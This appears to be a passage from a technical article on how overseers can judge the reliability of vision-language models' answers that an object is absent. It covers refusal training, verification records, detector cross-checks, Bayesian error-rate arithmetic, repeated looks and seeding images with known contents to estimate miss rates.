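| RC-GRPO (their method) | 69.6% | 61.1% | 67.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced a model that refused 95.4% of absent targets but correctly boxed fewer than a third of the present ones. "None" is much easier to learn than four coordinates, and the model overused it. The refusals also didn't carry over to other styles of description. On gRefCOCO, the model correctly returned no box for only 12.8% of the descriptions with no target (N-acc), so an overseer who had seen only the 95.4% would have been badly misled about how it handles differently styled requests.

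RC-GRPO changes GRPO in three ways. First, it puts a "none" answer into any group that lacks one. Without this, if the model is asked to find a dog that isn't in the image and all eight answers in a group are boxes, they all score zero and GRPO learns nothing from them. Second, its rewards discourage needless refusals. When the target is present, a good box earns 1, a bad box 0 and "none" −1. When it is absent, "none" earns 1 and any box 0. Third, examples without a target count half as much as those with one.

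These numbers determine when "none" is the better answer. Suppose the model assigns probability p to the target being present and could box it accurately. Leaving aside how GRPO rescales rewards, the expected reward is p for a box and ½(1 − p) − p for "none", so "none" is better only if p is below 20%. With full weight for absent targets, the threshold would be 33%. The experiments show a similar trade-off between N-acc and P-acc. In a version of the method without explanations, they were 74.5% and 60.9% with full weight, and 19.6% and 73.6% with a weight of 0.2.

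That last result is slightly better than a pure trade of P-acc for N-acc, because P-acc is the same as before the training and N-acc is 14 points higher. But P-acc can stay level even if the model refuses some present targets. The untrained model failed on 26.4% of them, mostly by putting the box in the wrong place, and refusing those targets instead would leave P-acc unchanged. So the drop from 73.6% to 69.6% under RC-GRPO doesn't show how many present targets the model wrongly refused, which an overseer who receives only the refusals needs to know. The share could be well above 4%, up to 30.4%.

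Which model is better depends on how often the target is absent, although Yang and colleagues say that a higher overall score means a strictly better model. The overall score is an average of P-acc and N-acc, and FineCops-Ref has three examples with a target for every one without. If more than about 39% of requests were for absent targets, DPO would score higher than RC-GRPO. A robot looking for an object in a building would be well above that percentage, since most of its camera images wouldn't include the object.

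A second stage of training teaches the model to explain its refusals, for example by answering that the dog is in front of the sofa rather than behind it. An overseer could check this with boxes around the dog and the sofa, which would confirm that this dog isn't behind the sofa, although another dog could be. If the model answers only "there is no dog", there is no mismatched dog to box. The training rewards explanations for containing the right words, not for evidence that the model looked in the right place. Human raters gave the explanations an average of 3.71 out of 5 for matching the image, up from 2.90 for the supervised model, so some explanations presumably still describe things that aren't there.

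### Checking a description one step at a time

*VIRO* keeps a more useful record, the set of boxes returned by each step of a short program. A language model writes the program from the description. For "the person to the left of the elephant", the program would find the elephants, find the people, and keep only people to the left of an elephant. If any step returns an empty set, the program stops and reports that there is no target.

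The step that finds objects has its own check on the boxes a detector proposes. For each crop, CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, compares the target's name with a list of common categories, one at a time. The software averages the resulting probabilities for the target's name, so 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for "elephant" against three other categories would give a score of 0.7. It discards crops that score below a threshold, which it can adjust for each category.

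*VIRO* correctly returned nothing for 50.2% of absent people and 52.9% of absent objects. It located 71.9% of present people and 60.8% of present objects, so the remaining 28.1% and 39.2% were either refused or boxed in the wrong place. The researchers also added the parts of the system one by one and measured the effect on people:

| System | Absent targets refused | Present targets located |
|---|---|---|
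| Detector alone | 22.8% | 57.1% |
| With the step-by-step program | 38.9% | 74.6% |
| With a check on spatial relations | 39.3% | 74.6% |
| With the CLIP check, one threshold | 43.1% | 74.4% |
| With the CLIP check, adjusted thresholds | 50.2% | 71.9% |

The program improved scores on both present and absent targets, so it made the system better at telling them apart. Adjusting the thresholds gained 7.1 points on absent targets but lost 2.5 on present ones, which looks more like the familiar trade-off between the two.

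How much an overseer can verify depends on where the program stopped. If it found an elephant and two people but neither person was to the left, the overseer can check the three boxes and confirm that neither of those two people fits the description. If the program found no elephant, the record contains at most some rejected crops, and it doesn't include an elephant that the detector never proposed. A simple question such as "is there a pedestrian?" involves only this step of finding the object. For absent-object questions, the record therefore shows which candidates the system considered and why it rejected them, but it can't establish that there were no others.

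### Evidence for each patch of the image

PROVE covers the whole image instead of a list of candidates. It shrinks every picture to 224 × 224 pixels and divides it into a grid of 14 × 14, or 196, patches. CLIP supplies a description of each patch as a list of numbers, and a small trained network turns it into two quantities, the evidence that the patch belongs to the target (e⁺) and the evidence that it doesn't (e⁻). From these it calculates:

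- total strength: s = 2 + e⁺ + e⁻
- estimated membership: μ = (1 + e⁺) / s
- vacuity, or lack of evidence: u = 2 / s

Each patch has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + e⁺ and 1 + e⁻. A patch with e⁺ = 8 and e⁻ = 0 has a strength of 10 and a membership of 0.9. Swapping the two values leaves the strength at 10 but lowers the membership to 0.1, which indicates background with high confidence. A patch with no evidence either way has a strength of 2, a membership of 0.5 and a vacuity of 1.

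The absence score for the image is A = −max s, the negative of its highest patch strength. If the highest strength is 10, A is −10 and the system treats the target as present. If it is 2.2, A is −2.2, a higher score that points to absence.

The strongest patch can be one that the network confidently rejects. When the target is present, PROVE's training encourages firm evidence for it in the patches that show it and firm evidence against it in the rest. When the target is absent, the training pulls every patch towards no evidence either way. Nautiyal and colleagues chose this design because an image full of confident background would look just like the background around a present target. The record for an absent car therefore consists of 196 findings closer to "not enough evidence" than to "no car here".

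The table compares this score with two alternatives, first for people, then for objects. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example without a target gets a higher absence score than a randomly chosen example with one, so 0.5 is chance. The researchers set each threshold on separate data so that the system would keep at least 90% of present targets.

| Absence score | AUROC | Absent targets refused | Present targets wrongly refused |
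|---|---|---|---|
| PROVE, all evidence | 0.849 / 0.813 | 65.7% / 66.9% | 7.2% / 13.1% |
| PROVE, only evidence for the target | 0.829 / 0.801 | 64.4% / 67.4% | 11.7% / 20.4% |
| Similar network with one plain score per patch | 0.823 / 0.789 | 64.3% / 67.1% | 13.6% / 25.1% |

Counting the evidence against the target mainly reduced wrong refusals. If a small target produces little evidence of its own, the confident background around it can still indicate that it is there. But this makes the score harder for an overseer to interpret, because the deciding patch may not show the target.

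The patch record lets the overseer check more than a bare "no" would. They can find the patch with the highest membership and request a crop of it from the original photograph. One of PROVE's maps shows a small remaining peak for an absent car, and a single crop could settle what caused it. The overseer can also see which areas were rejected with high confidence and which were uncertain, although nearly all of them should be uncertain in an image without the target.

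None of this is a search of every region. The network computes each patch's evidence using information from all the other patches, so the 196 values aren't independent local checks. The values also depend heavily on training with absent targets. When Nautiyal and colleagues removed that part of the training, AUROC fell to 0.56 and 0.57, close to chance. The resolution is also very low. In a 1,600 × 1,200 photograph, the distant pedestrian who was 15 pixels wide and 40 high would shrink to about 2 by 7 pixels and cover only 6% of a patch. We should expect weak evidence everywhere whether the pedestrian is absent or too small for CLIP to recognise.

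*Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) uses the strongest location more directly. To score the caption "no chair", its method measures the evidence for a chair in the whole image and in each cell of a 2 × 2 and a 3 × 3 grid, then takes the highest value, e. The score is 2c − e, where c is a reference value that separates typical evidence for present objects from typical evidence for absent ones. If c is 0.25, evidence of 0.30 gives "no chair" a score of 0.20, and evidence of 0.15 gives it 0.35. An overseer could look at the crop that produced e, which is easier to interpret than PROVE's strongest patch.

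The method performs best when it compares the captions in a multiple-choice question with each other. If there is more evidence for a chair than for a table, "no table" scores higher than "no chair", even if the image contains both. Pokhrel and colleagues say they aim to rank descriptions correctly, not to provide calibrated probabilities of absence or independent verification.

### A detector as a second opinion

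An overseer could also run a separate model. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) verify claims that an object is present by rephrasing the query and checking whether the answers keep pointing to the same region (*Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*). Answers that point to different regions are a good reason to doubt a "yes", but they are weaker support for a "no", because a system that can't recognise a half-hidden object may give inconsistent answers too.

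The DASH search for misleading photographs used a detector, OWLv2, to check that an object was absent. OWLv2 returns a fixed number of boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Augustin and colleagues counted the object as absent if the highest confidence was below 0.1. To test this rule, people looked at ten random photographs for each of the 380 objects. The object was clearly absent in 87% of them and visible in 5.2%, and the other 7.8% were ambiguous.

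A few categories accounted for most of these errors, and most objects had none. Some of the missed objects were tiny, but the detector also missed pots and taps in plain view, and it didn't count vans as cars. The ambiguous photographs included aerial views in which nobody could tell a barn from a house. The reliability of a detector's "no" therefore depends a lot on the object, and the average error rate of 5.2% is too high for most objects and too low for a few.

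The 5.2% isn't the detector's miss rate but the share of its "no" answers that were wrong, in an unusual set of photographs. Every photograph in the sample had passed three filters:

1. It resembled a photograph found with one of the synthetic images that DASH designs to fool PaliGemma but not the detector.
2. The detector's confidence was below 0.1.
3. PaliGemma answered "yes".

The third filter probably raises the error rate, because a "yes" from PaliGemma is some evidence that the object is there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 photographs show the object, and that the detector misses 10 of these and correctly reports nothing for the 950 without it. About 1% of the detector's 960 "no" answers are then wrong. If PaliGemma answers "yes" for 9 of the 10 missed objects and for 95 of the photographs without the object, keeping only the photographs with a "yes" leaves 104,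 and 8.7% of them show the object. The effect of the first filter is harder to judge. It is meant to select scenes without the object, which should lower the error rate, but it may also favour photographs that the detector handles badly.

When a VLM answers "no", by contrast, a detector that returns no box agrees with it. In the invented example, only one of the 856 photographs for which both reported nothing would contain the object. But that assumes PaliGemma recognises the objects the detector missed as well as it recognises others. If the two tend to miss the same tiny bicycles, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the object is absent, and the people in this test never looked at photographs for which PaliGemma had answered "no".

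The reliability of a "no" also depends on the threshold. *MissingBench-Verified* ran OWLv2 at its default setting to look for missing parts of objects. With equal numbers of present and absent parts, the detector's "no" would have been right only 61% of the time. A threshold as low as 0.1 makes a "no" more reliable because the rule accepts an absence only when the detector finds almost nothing. It also produces more false alarms, but the overseer can at least inspect them.

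Even when no box passes the threshold, the detector has a best candidate, perhaps with a confidence of 0.08. An overseer who asks for that crop might discover that the "absent" car is a van. But if the question is about a bicycle that is a speck across the street, and the best box is around a rubbish bin, the crop will look like good evidence for the mistaken "no".

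## How far a "no" can be trusted at the measured error rates

When no crop can confirm a "no", the overseer has to judge the answer by how often such answers are wrong. The overseer can calculate this from the miss rate, the true negative rate and a rough estimate of how common the object is.

### From error rates to odds

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 photographs show a bicycle. With Neuhaus and Hein's corrected POPE labels, PaliGemma-3B has a miss rate of 13.3% and a true negative rate of 96.6%. At these rates, it would answer "no" for 6.6 of the 50 photographs with a bicycle and 917.5 of the 950 without one, so about 0.7% of its "no" answers would be wrong.

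The same reasoning works for any base rate p, miss rate m and true negative rate t. Of N images, the model answers "no" to N × p × m that show the object and to N × (1 − p) × t that don't. Dividing the first number by the second gives

odds of presence after a "no" = p/(1 − p) × m/t.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the object is there after a "no" are the odds before the model answered multiplied by what medical statisticians call the negative likelihood ratio. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, describe a likelihood ratio as how many times more likely a test result is in people with the disease than in people without it. For PaliGemma-3B the ratio is 0.138, so a "no" reduces the odds that the object is there to about a seventh, whatever they were before. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o).

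When an object is very likely to be present, it can remain more likely than not even after a "no" cuts the odds to a seventh. Suppose 900 of 1,000 photographs of a busy crossing show a pedestrian. PaliGemma-3B would answer "no" to about 120 photographs with a pedestrian and 97 without, so about 55% of its "no" answers would be wrong. Each "no" is still evidence, since it lowers the probability of a pedestrian from 90% to 55%, but the overseer should still consider a pedestrian more likely than not.

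At low base rates, a "no" is usually right because the object is rare, and it is a mistake to credit the model for this. At a 5% base rate, a model that always answers "no" without seeing an image is right 95% of the time. But its miss rate and true negative rate are both 100%, so their ratio is 1 and the answer doesn't change the odds that the object is present. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* (Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example, a physical test for a type of cartilage tear in the shoulder. The test detects 66% of tears and is negative for 36% of healthy shoulders. In a group where 26% have the tear, a negative result is correct 75% of the time, only one percentage point more than the 74% of the group without a tear.

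A published reliability figure is therefore tied to the base rate of the test it came from. Li and colleagues fixed POPE's base rate at 50%, and after the relabelling about 43% of the questions are about present objects. Few real queues of photographs have base rates like these. The usual remedy is to take m and t from the test and supply one's own p. However, *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve for the joint assessment* points out that, in medical testing, such rates stay constant across populations only if nothing but the presence of the disease affects the result. Pedestrians are rarer on a motorway than at a crossing, and they are probably also further away and more blurred, so m may rise as p falls.

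Deeks and Altman also warn that reducing a test with many possible results to two can discard useful information. A VLM's answer gives more than two possible results if the overseer can see the scores behind it. In Jayakumar and Thilak's measurements of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the gap between the scores for "no" and "yes" tended to be narrower for misses than for correct "no" answers. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed (they can't be exactly, since none is negative), a gap of 0.2 is about three times as common among misses as among correct "no" answers, and a gap of 2.5 is about a quarter as common. With that model's error rates on the adversarial set and a base rate of 50%, a "no" is wrong 20% of the time on average. Under the same assumption about the gaps, it would be wrong about 42% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and about 6% when it is 2.5.

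### Last by F1, first by the reliability of a "no"

The corrected counts give the reliability of a "no" for each of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. The table shows three of them, and its last three columns apply the formula to other base rates.

| Model | Rank by F1 | Reliability of a "no" | m/t | Wrong "no" at 5% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 14 | 90.5% | 0.138 | 0.7% | 12.1% | 55% |
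| Ovis2-4B | 1 | 96.3% | 0.050 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 31% |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 17 | 99.8% | 0.003 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 2.5% |

Ovis2-4B has the best F1 but only the eighth most reliable "no". The four models with the most reliable "no" answers rank 17th, 10th, 15th and 12th by F1. Precision is an even worse guide to reliability. The three models with the highest precision, all from the PaliGemma family, have the least reliable "no" answers. An overseer who judged every model by inspecting its boxes would have rated these three highest.

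The ratio m/t explains this. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO has a strong yes-bias and wrongly answers "yes" for a fifth of absent objects, so its t is 79.4%, compared with 96.6% for PaliGemma-3B. But its miss rate, m, is less than a fiftieth of PaliGemma-3B's, so its m/t is still far lower. A model that answers "yes" on slight evidence misses a bicycle only when it finds almost nothing in the photograph that looks like one, which is rare.

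Most of this advantage could come from a lower threshold for answering "yes" rather than from better vision. Lowering PaliGemma-3B's threshold to match InternVL2.5-26B-MPO's miss rate, as in the signal-detection example, would reduce the share of its "no" answers that are wrong from 12.1% to about 0.4% at a 50% base rate.

Yes-bias makes a "no" more trustworthy only if the remaining "no" answers depend on what is in the picture. A model that ignores the picture and answers "yes" to a random 95% of questions misses only 5% of objects, but it also answers "no" to only 5% of absent ones, so m/t is 1 and its "no" is worthless. Medical students learn a rule of thumb, SNOUT, that a negative result on a sensitive test rules the disease out. Baeyens and colleagues object that the rule ignores the base rate and the true negative rate. They also write that low sensitivity with high specificity makes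 a negative result more reliable than the reverse, but their own table shows the opposite. Deeks and Altman report a convention that a ratio below 0.1 is strong evidence against a disease in most circumstances. Ovis2-4B's ratio of 0.050 meets that threshold, yet at a 90% base rate nearly a third of its "no" answers would be wrong.

The overseer pays for a low miss rate in false alarms. In the collection of 1,000 photographs with 50 bicycles, the three models would do as follows:

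| Model | Bicycles found | Bicycles missed | False "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 43.4 | 6.6 | 32 |
| Ovis2-4B | 47.6 | 2.4 | 52 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 49.9 | 0.1 | 196 |

Switching from PaliGemma-3B to Ovis2-4B adds four or five false alarms for each additional bicycle found. Switching from Ovis2-4B to InternVL2.5-26B-MPO adds about 64. If an overseer needs ten seconds to look at a box and dismiss it, each of those last bicycles takes more than ten minutes of work. That would be too much for sorting holiday pictures but well worth it for finding a missing person. The number of false alarms also depends on which objects are absent, since InternVL2.5-26B-MPO gave a false "yes" for 11% of randomly chosen absent objects but 31% of those that usually appear alongside what is in the picture.

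The figures for this model's "no" are also much less certain than they look, because they rest on about three missed objects. At a 90% base rate, a true miss rate between 0.05% and 0.7% would mean that between 0.6% and 7% of its "no" answers are wrong.

### Looking again

An overseer who doubts a "no" can ask for another look. If the looks are independent, a model with miss rate m misses the object n times in a row with probability mⁿ. In the robot study by Shrote and colleagues, the model missed 33.3% of visible targets overall, so three independent looks would miss 3.7% of them. The model missed the blue office chair 66.7% of the time, so three looks would still miss it about 30% of the time, and it would take twelve looks to get below 1%.

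The 3.7% is too low even if the looks are independent, because it cubes the average miss rate instead of averaging the cubed miss rates for each target. Three looks would miss 30% of the chairs, 24% of the stools, almost none of the people and none of the cones. Weighted by the number of images of each target, the average is 13%, more than three times as high. The model finds the easy targets at the first look, so the targets left for later looks are mostly chairs and stools.

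Repeated looks weren't independent. At the eight viewpoints to which the robot kept returning, the system missed the target on 54.2% of visits. If visits were independent, three in a row would all miss 16% of the time. But after a miss, the next visit also missed 87.0% of the time, which raises that figure to about 41%. Runs of six identical results occurred at six of the eight viewpoints, compared with about 3% of viewpoints expected if visits were independent.

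Shrote and colleagues tested several rules for deciding, after repeated misses, that an object was gone, using visits with the object in place and visits after they had removed it. Rules that required one, two or three misses gave the right answer at all eight viewpoints once the object was gone, but at only three while it was there. Requiring six misses gave the right answer at five viewpoints while the object was there, but still failed at every viewpoint for the chair. They also adapted a second published method, which updates beliefs after each look. Starting from a 90% probability that the object was there, this method performed like the six-miss rule. Starting from 95%, it never declared an object gone while it was there, but it also never detected that one had been removed.

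In the formula, the mistake is to multiply by m/t once for every look. The system gave no false "yes" in the study, so m/t for the chair is about 0.67. If the overseer starts at even odds, one "no" lowers the probability of a chair to 40%, and six independent "no" answers would lower it to 8%. If the other five only repeat the first, the probability should stay at 40%.

A model asked again about the same image always returns the same answer under greedy decoding. Sampling may occasionally produce a different word, but the model still uses the same visual tokens. A second look helps when it changes whatever caused the miss, for example by enlarging a region in which the object covered less than one token. Moving the camera is only sometimes enough. When Shrote and colleagues counted only misses from clearly different positions or angles, the rule still led to wrongly giving up on 18 of 48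 runs with the object in place, and all 18 involved the blue chair.

If one "yes" is enough to flag an image, three independent checks would also raise the false-yes rate from 3.4% to 10% for PaliGemma-3B and from 21% to 50% for InternVL2.5-26B-MPO.

### One "no" for a whole collection

People often need to check many images at once, for example to remove every photograph that shows a particular child or to certify that no frame from a site camera shows a person inside a barrier. If k images contain the object and the model misses it in each one independently with probability m, the probability of at least one miss is 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ.

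| Model | 1 image with the object | 10 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 13% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| Ovis2-4B | 5% | 38% | 99% |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |

Even the model that missed about one object in 400 would probably fail to remove every photograph if there were a thousand of them.

A large set of "no" answers can easily include a missed object even when each answer is very likely to be right. Suppose 1% of images show the object and PaliGemma-3B has answered "no" for 500 images. Each "no" has a 0.14% chance of being wrong, so the chance that all 500 are right is 0.9986^500, or about 50%.

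A model wrongly reports that an object appears nowhere in a collection only if it misses the object in every image that contains it, whereas a single miss is enough to make a claim to have found every instance false. If k images contain the object and the model misses it in each with independent probability m, the chance of missing it in all of them is mᵏ. For PaliGemma-3B, that is 13% when one image contains the object and 0.2% when three do. "None of these frames shows a person" is therefore least reliable when a person appears in only one frame.

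When misses tend to occur together, the model is more likely to list every photograph of an object, but also more likely to miss the object entirely. Take three photographs of the blue chair, each with a miss rate of 67%. If the misses are independent, the model misses at least one photograph 96% of the time and all three 30% of the time. If the photographs are so alike that the model finds the chair in all of them or in none, both figures are 67%.

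### Planting images with known contents

These calculations need a miss rate for the overseer's own images, which ordinary work can't provide because missed objects have no boxes to check. Baeyens and colleagues describe the medical version of this problem, verification bias, in which doctors don't consistently give the definitive test to patients whose first result was negative, and may count those patients as healthy. An overseer who left "no" answers unchecked and counted them as correct would record a miss rate of zero for any model.

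Airports solve this problem with software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). The software tracks which b images contain an inserted weapon, so it can show screeners at once whether they found it and record the share they find. At the airport in that study, the share was 88%. Many countries require such a system, and under EU rules screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

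An overseer can estimate a model's miss rate by adding images known to contain the object to its queue at random, with the same question, file format and resolution as the rest. The share of these added images that receive a "no" is the estimate, and nobody has to look at the other images.

Waiting for real cases would take far too long. Targets appear in well below 1% of cancer screenings and baggage checks (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives an incidence of about 115 breast cancers per 100,000 in Australia. At that rate, finding 300 cases would take about 260,000 screenings.

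To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the overseer needs 299 independent seeds without a miss. If the rate were exactly 1%, the model would get through n seeds without a miss with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n exceeds ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons who report no complications. After n cases without one, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, which is 1% for 300 cases.

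The test is so strict that a model with a true miss rate of 0.5%, well inside the target, would get through 299 seeds without a miss only 22% of the time. An overseer can allow one miss by using 473 seeds, or two by using 628, but should choose the number of seeds and allowed misses beforehand, because anyone who keeps adding seeds until the result looks good will eventually pass a model that should have failed. Large collections require many more seeds. To have a 95% chance of finding all of 100 images that contain the object, the model needs a miss rate of about 0.05%, and demonstrating that takes about 5,800 seeds without a miss.

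A rougher estimate of the miss rate needs fewer seeds and can still be very useful when combined with the boxes. If the model misses a share m of the objects present, and the overseer has confirmed T real objects by inspecting boxes, then the model has missed about T × m/(1 − m) objects. The overseer can calculate this without knowing the base rate or looking at any full photograph. Suppose a model answers "no" to 9,300 of 10,000 photographs, the overseer confirms 400 of its 700 boxes, and the model misses 60 of 300 seeds. The miss rate is then about 20%, the photographs contain about 500 objects, and about 100 of the "no" answers, or 1.1%, are wrong. The uncertainty from the seeds alone puts the number of misses anywhere from 75 to 133.

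Seeding known targets is harder with people than with a model, because the seeds change how people search. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold as the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. The students missed fewer Ts when the researchers added trials with feedback, either by mixing in 50 displays with a known target or by inserting a short block in which half the displays had one. But when there were two possible targets, the benefit for each depended on how often the extra displays had contained it. Eye tracking suggested that the students directed their search towards things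 that looked like the frequent target, rather than inspecting more items.

A person's success on planted targets may overstate their success on everything else. A VLM that receives each image in a fresh conversation has no memory of the previous ones, so planted targets shouldn't affect its other answers. They could if the software sends many images in one request.

### What the seeds have to resemble

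Planted targets can be too easy. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the airport's planted images, and they considered 34% unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects or lay at odd angles. Others were in places where no attacker would leave them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners found 65% of the images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. The researchers conclude that the 88% probably overestimates how many real weapons the screeners would find, although the scores are still useful for comparing screeners.

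Pasting a cut-out pedestrian into street photographs would risk the same problem, since a model might respond to the sharp outline. Real photographs avoid this, but someone has to know that they contain the object. If the seeds are photographs in which the same model has already found a pedestrian, it will find nearly all of them again, and the estimated miss rate will be close to zero whatever the true rate. Seeds chosen by human annotators are better, but they include only what annotators notice, and PaliGemma-3B did far worse on the few objects that COCO's annotators had overlooked. The best method is to put the object in the scene, as Shrote and colleagues did with their chair, and photograph it from where the real cameras will be.

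The mix of seeds matters as much as their quality. With seeds that are 90% traffic cones and 10% blue chairs, the robot's model would miss about 7% of them. In a building with 10% cones and 90% chairs, it would miss 60%. Medical researchers call a related problem spectrum bias. Baeyens and colleagues explain that a test looks more accurate than it is when the study leaves out patients with mild or borderline disease. For images, the borderline cases are small, blurred and half-hidden objects.

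The seeds should also differ from each other, because the calculation of 299 assumes independent trials. Using 299 consecutive frames of one parked bicycle would be closer to running a single trial.

Seeds can't reveal a kind of miss they don't include, however many are used. Suppose all the seeds show pedestrians close to the camera, and the model finds every one. If 5% of real pedestrians are distant and the model misses 80% of those, its true miss rate is at least 4%, and 10,000 more correct answers about nearby pedestrians wouldn't lower it. The overseer needs a separate batch for each condition, including distant pedestrians, night, rain and people behind glass. At 299 seeds each, 20 such batches would take 5,980 images and still leave untested any condition that nobody thought to include.
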